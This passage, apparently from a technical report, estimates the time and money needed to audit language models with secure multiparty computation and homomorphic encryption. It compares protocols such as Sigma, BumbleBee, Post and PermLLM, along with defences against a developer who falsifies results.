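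Park and colleagues' system encrypts only the last 128 tokens of the prompt, and the server reads the rest unencrypted. That would suit an audit with public instructions and worked examples followed by a short secret question. But 128 encrypted tokens already have over half a million internal values per layer, enough to fill several ciphertexts. That would leave little empty space for a second item, so an auditor who wanted to go faster would need a second cluster.

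### Checking several guessed tokens in one pass

Parties can also batch positions within a single answer. Because one pass gives a prediction after every token, a model can check a sequence of guessed tokens all at once. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* applies this to two-party inference in a method called Post. In an audit, it would work as follows:

1. The auditor runs a small public model on its own machine, without encryption, and drafts the next few tokens of the answer.
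2. The two parties put all the drafted tokens through the secret model in one secure pass.
3. They compare the probability $p$ that the secret model gives each drafted token with the probability $q$ from the public model. They accept the token if $p$ is at least $q$, and otherwise accept it with probability $p/q$. A token with $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.4$ has an 80% chance.
4. At the first rejection, the auditor discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens that the secret model favours more than the public one did. If every token passes, the auditor draws one extra token from the secret model's prediction.

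Even a useless draft therefore yields one token per pass, as ordinary decoding does. The rule for accepting and replacing tokens gives exactly the same distribution of answers as the secret model alone, so the method doesn't distort the score.

The method pays off because a pass over several tokens takes little longer than a pass over one. The experiments used encrypted matrix products from Nimbus and non-linear functions from BumbleBee, as well as a second framework for GPT-2. The time for 16 tokens, as a multiple of the time for one, was:

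| Bandwidth | One-way delay | 16 tokens against one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Gbps | 1 ms | 1.26–1.77× |
| 1 Gbps | 10 ms | 1.21–1.55× |
| 400 Mbps | 40 ms | 1.21–1.43× |
| 200 Mbps | 80 ms | 1.07–1.40× |

The time spent waiting on the network is nearly the same for one token as for 16. The amount of encrypted arithmetic grows slowly at first because a single token leaves much of a ciphertext empty. Only the data sent for non-linear functions grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. The ratio of the 16-token time to the one-token time is highest on the network with the shortest delay, where the fixed waiting makes up less of the total.

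Checking the guesses involves a division, and the parties have to pick out one entry from a vocabulary of 32,000 without revealing which. Post replaces the division with a multiplication and selects the entry before the secure comparison, instead of comparing all 32,000. For eight drafted tokens with Vicuna-7B, a model based on LLaMA, this cut the checking time from 28 seconds to 1.5. One of the model's 32 layers takes 8.7 seconds on the same network, so the whole pass takes roughly four and a half minutes.

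The saving depends on how often the guesses are right. If each token has an independent chance $\alpha$ of acceptance, a draft of $g$ tokens yields on average

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{g+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens per pass. On GSM8K, a public model with 160 million parameters had 54% of its tokens accepted by Vicuna-7B. After training to imitate Vicuna's outputs, it had 69% accepted. With eight-token drafts, those rates give 2.1 and 3.1 tokens per pass. The GSM8K audit would need about 85,000 decode passes instead of 262,481. Across all the models, tasks and networks tested, Post was 2.1 to 6.0 times faster than ordinary secure decoding.

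About a million tokens of the private model's output were enough for the extra training, and they cost around $10 through a typical public interface. The auditor would have to collect them with unrelated questions, since sending the secret items through that interface would reveal those items. The auditor also has to see each answer as the model generates it, so Post doesn't suit an audit designed to reveal only the final score.

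For an audit with many items, ordinary batching may work better than guessing. Post was designed for one user waiting for one answer, where only guesses can fill a pass. An auditor with 16 unfinished answers can fill it with the next real token of each, and none of that work is wasted. The matrix products are the same size either way, but attention takes longer with separate answers because each has its own earlier tokens to compare, so the ratios in the table are only a rough guide. Guessing is more useful towards the end of an audit, when a few long answers remain, or when memory is too small for many answers at once.

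### More machines

Batching reduces the total time the audit spends waiting, while adding machines spreads the same work over more hardware. Audit items don't depend on each other, so ten pairs of machines can split the items in the invented audit and finish in a tenth of the wall-clock time at the same total cost.

That holds as long as each pair still has full batches. Applied to 900 BERT-Base items with secret sharing on the fast wide-area link, the corrected model gives:

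| Pairs of machines | Items per batch | Wall-clock time | Total time across all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129 | 52 minutes | 0.9 hours |
| 7 | 129 | 7.4 minutes | 0.9 hours |
| 30 | 30 | 4.0 minutes | 2.0 hours |
| 900 | 1 | 3.0 minutes | 46 hours |

Going from one pair of machines to seven uses no extra machine time. With more than seven pairs, the batches shrink and more machines are idle while they wait for the network. The audit takes at least three minutes however many machines are used, because every item has to go through all of its rounds.

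Each pair also needs bandwidth between its two parties. Sigma sends about 12 GB during a 23-second Llama 2 7B pass, or roughly 4 Gbps counting both directions, so a handful of pairs would fill one 9.4 Gbps link. The dealer's connection is a tighter limit. Supplying one pair with fresh keys takes 90 Gbps per party, and ten pairs would need ten times that unless the keys were already on disk.

Splitting a single item across several processors is much less effective than giving each processor its own items. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) generated text under homomorphic encryption and split the bootstraps that could run at the same time across processors. With nanoGPT, a small model, each new token took 187 seconds on one H100 processor, and two or four processors cut that time by only 11 to 13%. Four processors working on four separate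 items would finish four tokens in the same 187 seconds. An auditor with thousands of items can always divide the work that way, so the number of items each machine can finish in an hour matters much more than the speed of a single item.

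## A worked bill for a 7-billion-parameter model

Rajore and colleagues calculated the cost of running four complete test sets under two-party secure inference. Their table is the closest thing to a published bill for a private audit of a language model. They ran Sigma through EzPC, Microsoft's open-source secure-computation toolkit, on two rented Azure machines. Each machine had one H100 graphics processor, 40 processor cores and 320 GB of memory, and a 24 Gbps link connected them.

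| Model and test | Items | Secure time per item | Whole test, secure | Whole test, ordinary | Total traffic | Traffic per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, film-review sentences (SST2) | 1,821 | 1.32 s | 40 minutes | 2.5 s | 1.4 TB | 0.79 GB |
| Airavata, sentence pairs in Indian languages (IndicXNLI) | 5,010 | 12.16 s | 16.9 hours | 42 s | 75.7 TB | 15.1 GB |
| Llama 2 7B, LAMBADA | 5,153 | 12.27 s | 17.6 hours | 4.6 minutes | 199 TB | 38.6 GB |
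| VGG16, photographs (ImageNet) | 10,000 | 0.33 s | 55 minutes | 5.5 s | 3.2 TB | 0.32 GB |

Each whole-test time is the published time per item multiplied by the number of items. Rajore and colleagues say they averaged over ten 100-token samples only when describing the ordinary and enclave runs, but they mention no other method for the secure runs, so the 17.6 hours is almost certainly an extrapolation from ten passages to 5,153.

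Airavata, a Hindi model built on Llama 2 7B, takes nearly the same time per item as Llama 2 under encryption. But its secure run is about 1,460 times slower than its ordinary run, while Llama 2's is 232 times slower. The difference comes entirely from the ordinary runs, which took 0.008 seconds for Airavata and 0.053 seconds for Llama 2. The secure run's time in seconds is therefore more useful for budgeting than the slowdown multiple.

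### The totals leave out the keys

Rajore and colleagues don't mention preprocessing, but their reported time and traffic are too low to include it. The curve fitted earlier to Sigma's key sizes gives about 206 GB of keys per party for a 100-token pass through Llama 2 7B. A 24 Gbps link needs at least 69 seconds to deliver that much, but the whole pass took 12 seconds. The reported traffic, 38.6 GB per item, is also much smaller than the keys.

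A machine with 320 GB of memory can hold the keys for only one item at a time, so parties running the full test would also have to load a new set after each item. The 17.6 hours does not include this loading time.

### 39 GB per item or 12

Gupta and colleagues measured 12.07 GB of online traffic for Sigma on Llama 2 7B with 128 tokens. Rajore and colleagues used Sigma with shorter prompts, and their total is more than three times as large. In the same table, the figure for Airavata, a model of the same size, is 15.1 GB.

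Longer passages can't explain the gap. Gupta and colleagues note that LAMBADA inputs are under 180 tokens. If Llama 2's traffic grew with prompt length as GPT-2's does, reaching 39 GB would take a prompt of more than 300 tokens.

The running times also count against the figure. An item takes only 0.11 seconds longer with Llama 2 than with Airavata, yet it supposedly sends 23.5 GB more. At 24 Gbps, that would take almost four extra seconds, even with the data split evenly between the two directions. So at least one of the two traffic totals can't come from the timed runs. The BERT-Base row looks fine, since 0.79 GB for 100 tokens is close to what we would expect from Gupta and colleagues' 0.99 GB for 128 tokens.

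The 39 GB may come from the weights. In Sigma's protocol, each party adds a mask to its input and sends the result to the other. The developer's input is the model, and the 6.48 billion weights in Llama 2's layers come to 38.9 GB at 48 bits each. The match may be a coincidence, because it leaves nothing for the rest of the traffic and the other rows show no such addition. But the masked weights have to cross the link at least once, and Gupta and colleagues' 12.07 GB is too small to include them. If the parties keep one mask for the whole audit, sending the weights costs less than a dollar at the prices below. If every key set comes with a fresh mask, as Sigma's key sizes suggest, the weights have to be sent again each time, which adds about 200 TB and $4,000.

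The discrepancy is unresolved, but it hardly affects the total, as the next table shows.

### The bill with a dealer

The bill below prices the LAMBADA audit twice, once with Rajore and colleagues' online figures and once with Gupta and colleagues'. Both columns use the 2025 Amazon prices that Huang and colleagues used, $0.001 per second for each machine and $0.02 per gigabyte over a dedicated line. Both also use Gupta and colleagues' key sizes, adjusted to 100 tokens in the first column.

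| | 100 tokens, H100s | 128 tokens, A6000s |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties' machines, online phase | $126 | $238 |
| Dealer's machine, generating keys | $84 | $104 |
| Online traffic | $3,980 | $1,244 |
| Keys sent to the auditor | $21,251 | $26,323 |
| Keys sent to the developer | $21,251 | $26,323 |
| **Total** | **$46,700** | **$54,200** |
| **Per item** | **$9.06** | **$10.52** |

The keys make up 91% of the first bill and 97% of the second, while the machines account for less than 1% of either. The same test without encryption would take 4.6 minutes on one machine and cost about 27 cents.

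An auditor who priced only one party's 1.3 petabytes of keys would be $26,000 short.

The machine rate is somewhat low because Huang and colleagues took it from an older Amazon machine, the closest single-processor match to their own, and an H100 costs more to rent. Multiplying the rate by ten would add about $1,900, or 4%, to the first bill. The rate would have to rise more than a hundredfold for machines to cost as much as data.

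The price of data matters much more. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) points out that parties running such a system in public clouds often have to use different providers, so that no single company can see both halves. Traffic between two providers may go over the open internet, and clouds have usually charged several times as much for that as for a dedicated line. At $0.08 per gigabyte, the two bills would come to roughly $186,000 and $216,000. In industry, the parties often use their own machines instead, so they pay no fee per gigabyte but need a line that can carry petabytes.

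Reusing the mask for the weights is the simplest saving and takes about $9,900 off the key charge. It also avoids the $4,000 that sending newly masked weights each time might cost.

The dealer could also avoid sending the keys over a long distance by renting one machine in the auditor's cloud and another in the developer's. Both machines would start from the same random seed, and each would generate only the keys for the party next to it. Clouds charge little or nothing for traffic between neighbouring machines, so this would remove almost all of the key charge and add about $100 for the second machine. The two bills would fall to roughly $4,300 and $1,700. Gupta and colleagues describe a dealer that sends its keys over the network, but their protocol seems to allow this arrangement too. Each cloud provider would host a machine holding the seed, however, so the dealer would have to run those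 machines in secure enclaves or trust both providers.

### Waiting for the keys or storing them

The bill above assumes that each set of keys arrives just as the parties need it. For the 128-token audit, each party must receive keys at about 90 Gbps. Renting three dedicated high-speed ports for the 33-hour online phase, at $0.0236 per second each, would add about $8,400.

With a 9.4 Gbps line to each party, delivering the keys takes 13 days. The parties can leave their machines running and process each item when its keys arrive. Keeping three machines on for 13 days costs $3,360, about $3,000 more than the machine cost included in the bill.

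Alternatively, the two parties can store all the keys before running the audit. Huang and colleagues put storage at $0.000096 per second for 5 TB, or about $250 a month. At that rate, storing 1.3 petabytes costs each party nearly $2,200 a day. Because the keys accumulate over 13 days and are used up over 33 hours, the two parties together would pay around $31,000 for storage, more than one and a half times the rest of the bill.

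Letting machines sit idle is therefore cheaper than storing keys, and the score arrives slightly sooner. Storing keys makes sense only if the auditor needs a result within a day or two of writing the questions.

### Why the fastest protocol is the most expensive

The volume of data therefore drives the cost at 7 billion parameters, as Huang and colleagues found for small models. They add that a faster connection can raise the cost because of the port fee.

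We can estimate the cost of each method from its times for BERT-Base. Comparing the same run at 1 and at 50 GB per second shows that it waits for about 18.5 GB of data with FSS and 3.9 GB with ordinary secret sharing, including preprocessing. At $0.02 per gigabyte, that data costs 37 cents and 8 cents per item. The FSS figure covers only one party's keys, and adding the other's would bring it to about 70 cents. Fully homomorphic encryption sends almost no data but occupies one machine for 149 seconds, which costs 15 cents. FSS is the most expensive of the three, although it has the shortest online time.

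The same holds at 1.3 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues ran GPT-Neo under CrypTen, a secret-sharing system, and under Sigma:

| GPT-Neo, 128 tokens | CrypTen | Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Online time | 108 s | 7.2 s |
| Online traffic | 46.9 GB | 4.0 GB |
| Keys for both parties | no keys; other preprocessing not reported | 152 GB |
| Price of the data listed | $0.94 | $3.13 |

CrypTen is 15 times slower, but its online traffic costs less than a third as much as Sigma's traffic and keys. It isn't ready for an audit. Gupta and colleagues point out that it rescales numbers with a shortcut that other researchers have shown to be insecure, and it ran out of graphics memory on Llama 2 7B. An auditor who can wait a week for the score would have good reason to want a secure version that fits in memory, because the design takes longer but uses less data, which is the more expensive of the two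 here.

### The same audit without a dealer

The audit could instead use BumbleBee. Lu and colleagues measured 7.96 minutes and 6.27 GB of traffic for an eight-token prompt. At that rate, 5,153 such prompts would occupy one pair of machines for 28.5 days and produce 32 TB of traffic.

The data would cost $646. Machines like the two in that test rent for roughly the same $0.001 per second, so they would add about $4,900. The total is around $5,600, or $1.08 per item, which is a tenth of the price with a dealer.

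But an eight-token prompt is far shorter than a LAMBADA passage. If time and traffic grow in proportion to length, a 128-token pass takes 2.1 hours and sends 100 GB. The audit would then occupy one pair of machines for 15 months and cost about $89,000 ($79,000 for machines and $10,000 for data). This estimate is too high if some of BumbleBee's time doesn't depend on prompt length, which may be the case. The linear projections alone would still cost about $52,000 in machine time.

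With prompts of equal length, the two routes' costs are of roughly the same order of magnitude, though the money buys different things. Better software or hardware could lower BumbleBee's machine charge a good deal. If the developer sent its encrypted weights only once, as in the Nimbus system, the gains estimated earlier would reduce the charge to between $31,000 and $45,000. Graphics processors might lower it more, but they aren't yet an option. When Ma and colleagues tried to run BumbleBee on one, the ordinary version of the model worked but the secure version failed to compile.

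### Slower links

Few auditors have a 24 Gbps connection to the developer, so the next table recalculates both bills for slower links. An asterisk marks a measured time per item multiplied by 5,153. All other cells use an estimated time per item, and no cell comes from a complete run.

| | 9.4 Gbps | 1 Gbps | 100 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sigma, 128 tokens** | | | |
| Online phase | 33 hours* | 6.5 days | 58 days |
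| Delivering keys to each party | 13 days | 122 days | 3.3 years |
| Price | $57,000 | $85,000 | $370,000 |
| **BumbleBee, 8 tokens** | | | |
| Whole protocol | 26 days | 28 days* | 57 days |
| Price | $5,100 | $5,600 | $10,600 |
| **BumbleBee, 128 tokens** | | | |
| Whole protocol | 410 days | 456 days | 918 days |
| Price | $81,000 | $89,000 | $169,000 |

The Sigma prices assume that all three machines stay on throughout and that the parties process each item as its keys arrive over a separate line of the same speed. The online time per item is 13 seconds of computing plus the time to send 12.07 GB. For Gupta and colleagues' 305-megabit link, this formula gives 5.5 minutes per item. They measured 5.7, so the formula is accurate enough for a budget. The BumbleBee estimates change only the sending time and ignore any extra network delay.

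If Rajore and colleagues' 38.6 GB figure is right after all, Sigma's online phase takes about 18 days at 1 Gbps and six months at 100 Mbps. The audit as a whole takes no longer, because the keys still arrive more slowly than the parties use them.

At 100 Mbps, neither system is practical for the full test. Most of Sigma's $370,000 bill at that speed is rent on machines that sit idle until the keys arrive. It would be better for the dealer to send the keys by courier, since each party's share would fit on about 66 disks of 20 TB.

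The 1 Gbps column understates how quickly BumbleBee could finish, because one pair of machines spends most of its time computing and uses only about a ninth of the link. Nine pairs could share the link and finish the 128-token audit in around 51 days for about the same money. Adding machines would not speed up Sigma at 1 Gbps, because sending its keys already fills the link. So on an ordinary business connection, BumbleBee could finish in less than half Sigma's time, despite being hundreds of times slower per token.

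### Other tests at the same prices

Applying the $9.06 price for a 100-token pass to the pass counts worked out earlier gives:

| Test | Forward passes | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 900 LAMBADA items (±3 points) | 900 | $8,200 |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | $46,700 |
| MMLU, answer by letter | 14,042 | $127,000 |
| HellaSwag, four endings each | 40,168 | $364,000 |
| GSM8K, 200-token answers | 263,800 | about $540,000 |

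A GSM8K decode step costs only about $2, because it needs fewer keys than a full pass. Reusing the mask for the weights would cut the cost of the test to roughly $33,000, and an auditor who needs written answers should insist on that change first. The GSM8K figures are the least certain in the table, because they depend on estimated decode steps.

The cheapest way to reduce any of these bills is to ask the model fewer questions. Accepting a margin of error of ±3 points on LAMBADA instead of ±1.3 saves $38,500 and requires no new cryptography.

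### Audits that people have completed

The best-documented secure audit is of a Stanford chest X-ray model with 7 million parameters, a thousandth of the size of Llama 2 7B. In *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, Soin, Bhatu and colleagues (2021) tested it on 1,149 images from seven sites in the United States and India. They used CrypTFlow2, an earlier part of EzPC that involves only two parties. They avoided a third party partly because it could add legal and compliance work, an objection that applies equally to Sigma's dealer.

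Each image took 15 minutes and 60 GB of traffic with encryption, compared with 0.3 seconds without it. The model's average AUROC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 on the first set of images and 0.90 on the second, with or without encryption.

Microsoft's *EzPC*, a 2022 account of the project, reports that running one of the two test sets, about 500 images, took five days and cost less than $100. That price can hardly include data transfer at the rates above, because the set's 481 images would generate 29 TB of traffic, or $577 at $0.02 per gigabyte. It is consistent with renting two ordinary cloud machines for five days at about 40 cents an hour each, presumably close enough together for the traffic to be free. If the hospital and the developer had used separate clouds, the bill would have been nearer $700.

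In the Llama 2 estimate, Sigma's online phase takes seconds per item, compared with 15 minutes in that pilot, and sends about a fifth as much data, even though the model is a thousand times larger. But with both parties' keys included, each item requires 523 GB, compared with 60 GB in the pilot.

Complete secure runs of language models exist only at a much smaller scale. Lu and colleagues ran BERT-base on 2,320 items from three standard tests, and state that they used the real protocol rather than a simulation. On two of the tests, accuracy was the same as in normal inference or 0.1 points lower. On the third, which uses a different measure, the score fell from 0.616 to 0.608. At their speed on 128-token inputs, all three tests would take about four days and transfer about 15 TB, though most of the sentences were probably shorter.

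Gupta and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B scored 69.92% on all 5,153 LAMBADA passages with Sigma's arithmetic and 70.17% normally, a net difference of 13 answers. Their software can also produce identical outputs without encryption, so these scores may not have come from a complete secure run. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of ways to check AI models offered as online services, found that most tests of cryptographic inference still stop at models the size of BERT. It adds that all of these methods require the provider to agree to run the protocol.

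Soin and colleagues argue that cost comparisons should include the alternative, which for a hospital can mean weeks or months of negotiating legal agreements. They expect the savings on lawyers to offset the cost of the extra computing and data, but leave the calculation to others. Their expectation is easy to believe for the X-rays, since avoiding a few hours of legal work would cover the $700 cost. The Llama 2 audit with a dealer costs about 70 to 80 times as much, so it would break even only if it replaced expensive agreements.

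## Which speed-ups an audit can accept

A faster protocol helps an auditor only if the score still describes the model that customers use and the questions and weights stay secret. Many published speed-ups only partly meet one of these conditions. Among the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 40 approximate some of the model's functions, 14 alter the model and 7 reproduce it exactly. Some of the fastest systems let one party see values from inside the model. Nearly all systems, fast or slow, also rely on the developer to follow the protocol.

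### Rounding

Sigma stores each number as a multiple of 1/4,096 and uses tables for functions such as the exponential. Its answers can therefore differ from those of the same model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues measured accuracy both ways. In these results, MRPC is a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing:

| Model and test | Items | Ordinary | Sigma | Net change in correct answers |
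|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, MRPC | 408 | 84.31% | 87.25% | +12 |
| GPT-2, LAMBADA | 5,153 | 32.46% | 33.28% | +42 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, LAMBADA | 5,153 | 57.46% | 57.81% | +18 |
| Llama 2 7B, LAMBADA | 5,153 | 70.17% | 69.92% | −13 |
| Llama 2 13B, LAMBADA | 5,153 | 73.14% | 72.99% | −8 |

Llama 2 7B's score drops by a quarter of a point, about a fifth of the ±1.3-point sampling margin for the passages. Even the 2.9-point rise on MRPC is within the ±3.5-point sampling margin for 408 items. An auditor who wants one overall score can accept errors of this size.

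The net change can be smaller than the number of answers that changed. Thirteen fewer correct answers could mean that 13 answers became wrong, or that 200 became wrong and 187 others became correct. If changes in either direction are equally likely, $D$ changes produce a net shift with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{D}$. A net loss of 13 would then be unremarkable if about 44 or more answers had changed, which is less than 1% of the test. The 12 extra correct answers on MRPC are harder to explain this way, because about 38 answers, or 9% of the test, would have to change.

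Changes to individual answers matter most in audits with a pass mark and in searches for rare failures. At a threshold of 70%, Llama 2 7B passes in ordinary arithmetic and fails under Sigma, so a pass mark needs a band around it in which the auditor declares no result. In a search for rare failures, the finding may rest on a single harmful answer. The developer can object that the deployed model would have answered differently, and the auditor can't check without revealing the question.

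Written answers are also sensitive to rounding, because every token depends on the ones before it. If rounding changed one token choice in 400, about 39% of 200-token answers would contain at least one change, and the text after it could differ too. Many of those answers would still reach the same final number, so the score might barely change, but an auditor who quotes the model's reasoning would be quoting text that customers might never see.

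Sigma's software can run the rounded arithmetic without encryption, so it takes little computation to measure how often rounding changes a model's answers. The developer can run the rounded and ordinary versions of the model on public questions and count how many answers differ. The auditor can do the same with the secret questions and an open-weight model.

That trial run should also test the range of numbers. Gupta and colleagues chose 48 bits for Llama 2 because that was enough to match its ordinary accuracy on the test. An auditor can't tune the setting on a secret test, and an unusual question could produce a number too large to fit, which would wrap around and spoil the answer. Adding a few bits is a sensible precaution, since each one makes a 48-bit number only about 2% longer.

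Some speed-ups depend on assumptions about the range of a protocol's inputs. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* uses the regular pattern of unusually large values in language models to narrow the range that each protocol must handle. It makes softmax more than five times faster, SiLU twice as fast and normalisation nearly twice as fast. Those steps take 5.2 seconds of Sigma's 23-second pass through Llama 2 7B, so gains of that size would save about 3 seconds. The method needs no retraining, and it suits an audit if the pattern also holds for the auditor's questions.

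### Changing the model

Researchers can save more time by replacing the functions that are slow to compute securely. MPCFormer, a system from 2023, replaces GeLU with a quadratic. Squaring a shared number takes one secure multiplication, while GeLU takes comparisons and table look-ups. However, GeLU is almost flat for large negative inputs and a quadratic is not, so the original weights no longer work well. The developer has to retrain the altered model to imitate the original.

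Cheng, Xia and colleagues report in *Mosformer* that the replacement often lowers accuracy by more than 5%, and that recovering it requires retraining. The speed-up is modest by current standards. Gupta and colleagues found Sigma 12 to 19 times faster than CrypTen, which MPCFormer is built on, and 6.4 times faster than MPCFormer. Those ratios suggest that the altered models run about two or three times faster than the originals under CrypTen. Sigma ran the original models, so an auditor with a dealer has no reason to accept the altered ones.

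Rathee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, reduce how much of the model needs protection. Their method, Marill, starts from a public model that a company has adapted with private data, and combines three changes:

- **Layer freezing.** The company retrains only the last layers. The auditor runs the earlier, public layers on its own machine, and the secure protocol starts where the private layers begin. If a quarter of the layers are private, the secure part costs a quarter as much.
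- **Low-rank adaptation (LoRA).** The company leaves each public weight matrix $W$ alone and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices $A$ and $B$.
- **Head merging.** Attention normally runs as many parallel "heads", each with its own softmax. Merging several heads into a wider one keeps all the weights but reduces the number of softmaxes.

LoRA saves work because the parties can keep the correction separate:

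$$X(W + AB) = XW + (XA)B$$

Each party can multiply its share of $X$ by the public $W$ without sending a message. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a correction of width 64, the number of secure multiplications per token falls from 16.8 million to about 524,000, a 32-fold reduction. If the time for every linear projection in BumbleBee's LLaMA-7B run fell by the same factor, the projections would take about 10 seconds instead of 316, and the whole pass would take about 170 seconds instead of 478.

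Altogether, Marill ran 3.6 to 11.3 times faster than an ordinary fine-tuned model under the same protocols, with 2.4 to 6.9 times less traffic. The altered models typically kept over 90% of the ordinary model's performance at writing code, chatting and translating.

Losing accuracy to a speed-up is serious in an audit. If the deployed model scores 70% and the altered model keeps 90% of that, the audit reports 63%. Running more items won't help, because the error comes from testing a different model. The loss may also be uneven. Retraining the altered model to imitate the original matches their behaviour on the training examples, but auditors often choose questions unlike those examples. Refusals learned in safety training could weaken in the altered model, or it could refuse more often.

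The developer could deploy the altered model, which would make the score accurate again. This is realistic for a company that already sells private inference, the use Rathee and colleagues have in mind. But a company that serves its model without private inference would be giving every customer a worse product to make an occasional audit cheaper.

If a company has already adapted a public model with LoRA, the auditor can use the faster form of the equation above without altering the model. Both sides give the same result apart from rounding, so the audit still tests the product itself. The same is true if the company trained only the last layers from the start. The auditor should therefore ask how the company built the product before rejecting these methods. Neither method helps with a model that a developer trained from scratch, because none of its weights are public.

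### Shuffling values instead of hiding them

*PermLLM* leaves the model unchanged and gains speed by weakening secrecy. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it to generate text with the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM-6B at about three seconds per token, on a 1 Gbps link with a 10-millisecond round trip. The traffic was about 20 Mb, and the predictions matched the original model's exactly. Under the earlier price assumptions, the 262,481 decode steps in GSM8K would take nine days and cost less than $1,700, plus the cost of delivering the material that a third party prepares in advance. The estimate for Sigma was $33,000, even with reused masks for the weights.

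The saving comes mainly from the non-linear functions. Suppose a layer produces the values 3, −1 and 5. The developer picks a secret order, and the auditor receives the actual values in that order, as 5, 3 and −1. The auditor applies the function to each one without encryption, and the parties then restore the original order under secret sharing. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is safe in practice because a layer has thousands of values, far too many to guess their order.

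Later research has shown that an attacker doesn't have to guess. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recovered close approximations of the weights of GPT-2 and the 70-million-parameter Pythia from shuffled values, using queries that cost about a dollar. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) broke a related scheme, SAFHIRE. Its attack extracted every linear layer of a small image classifier without error, using 5,712 queries, slightly more than the number of passages in LAMBADA.

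Nobody in these two studies recovered the weights of a 6-billion-parameter model from PermLLM itself, but Kim and Lee place it in the same class of schemes and cite other researchers who recovered users' input tokens from it. PermLLM therefore may not protect the developer's weights or the auditor's questions. Das and colleagues advise against statistical schemes of this sort when the weights must stay private, and a developer would be right to refuse one.

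An auditor can still borrow a part of PermLLM's design that doesn't depend on shuffling. PermLLM masks the weights once, in a preparation phase that the parties repeat only if the model changes. Sigma's keys seemed to allow the same saving, and PermLLM already achieves it at 6 billion parameters.

### A developer who cheats

Cheating can be very simple under semi-honest security. Suppose the auditor and the developer each hold a share of the number of correct answers, and the shares add up to that number modulo 100. The auditor's share is 62 and the developer's is 50, so the count is 12. If the developer sends 55 instead of 50, the count becomes 17. The auditor can't notice the change, because every share looks random.

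A standard defence attaches a tag to every shared value. The tag is the value multiplied by a secret key that neither party knows, and it is also shared between them. If the key is 13, the tag for 12 is 156, which counts as 56. If the developer changes the 12 to 17, the tag would have to be 13 × 17 = 221, which counts as 21. The developer would have to add 5 × 13 = 65 to its share of the tag, which it can't do without knowing the key. Real systems use keys long enough that the chance of guessing one is negligible.

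Each value now needs an accompanying second value, so a reasonable first guess is that traffic and key material double. That would raise the cost of the LAMBADA audit with a dealer from $46,700 to about $93,000. No one has measured the actual increase for a model of that size.

Existing measurements come from much smaller models. Mosformer, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, runs on three servers and tolerates one that cheats. All three repeat parts of the work, so a single server can't change a result unnoticed. The largest models in its tests are BERT and GPT-2. Each 32-bit comparison takes 18 rounds and 760 bits of traffic. Accuracy stays within 2% of the original models'.

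Cheng and colleagues report that Privformer, an earlier three-server system with malicious security, was about five times slower than Ditto, a semi-honest system, on a basic transformer. Mosformer was 3.4 to 5.3 times faster than Privformer and Falcon, another malicious-security system, and this speed-up would close most of that gap. On BERT and GPT-2, Mosformer's online phase was 1.2 to 9 times faster than several semi-honest systems, including BumbleBee and PUMA.

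Those ratios don't show that malicious security adds no overhead, because they compare different designs and the online times exclude Mosformer's heavy key generation, which happens in the offline phase. Mosformer also needs a third organisation to take part in every step. That organisation must not collude with either side, though the protocol can detect cheating if it acts alone. If the older system's fivefold slowdown applied to the whole LAMBADA bill, the audit would cost about $233,000, which is a pessimistic figure for a newer design.

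*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides malicious security for many parties. Its traffic for non-linear functions grows in proportion to the number of parties, rather than with the square of that number as in earlier systems. The paper reports running times up to 18.9 times shorter than those of other frameworks, including MP-SPDZ and MD-ML, and up to 103 times less communication. Those frameworks are also maliciously secure, so the ratios do not show how much slower SMASH is than a semi-honest protocol. An audit with two or three parties would also gain much less from the better scaling than one with ten. SMASH is among the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, and none of the dense models run in 2025 or 2026 had more than 8 billion parameters.

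*SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) is the closest two-party match to Sigma, and it uses FSS with protection against cheating. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made that approach 1.5 to 2.7 times faster and cut its communication on BERT-base by two thirds. Both still need a dealer to supply the keys. Cheng and colleagues call malicious security for two-party transformer inference an open problem, and an auditor without a dealer or a third server should plan on BumbleBee's weaker guarantee.

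### Holding the developer to one model

Even under malicious security, the developer could supply a better-behaved model for the audit than the one it sells. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conan* that most work on secure inference has focused on privacy and overlooked the quality and reliability of the service.

Before the audit, the developer can publish a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the weights. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights, and the developer can't later find different weights that match it. The two parties then have to check that the weights used in the protocol produce the same fingerprint.

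We can roughly estimate the cost of that check for LLaMA-7B, whose weights take up 13 GB at 16 bits each. A fingerprint built from AES needs about one encryption for every 16 bytes, or 810 million in all. At the rates given earlier for AES in a garbled circuit, the check would send about 166 TB, which would cost $3,300 at $0.02 per gigabyte and take 39 hours at 9.4 Gbps. Malicious security would increase these figures, while the newer methods based on oblivious transfer could greatly reduce them. The parties need to run the check only once per model if they use the same tagged shares of the weights for every item, which also prevents the developer from changing models halfway through.

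A matching fingerprint shows that the developer tested the model it committed to, but someone still has to check that the product uses that model. Zero-knowledge proofs could do this for public questions, because they let the developer prove that an answer came from the committed model without revealing the weights. They don't hide the questions from the developer, so they can't replace the private audit.

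Spot checks take less time and communication, and they test the model's answers directly. *Fusion* describes a protocol in which the user mixes questions with known answers among the real ones. The server can't tell them apart, so if it uses a worse model or departs from the protocol, it gets some of the known questions wrong. The protocol was 48 times faster than an existing maliciously secure one and used 31 times less communication.

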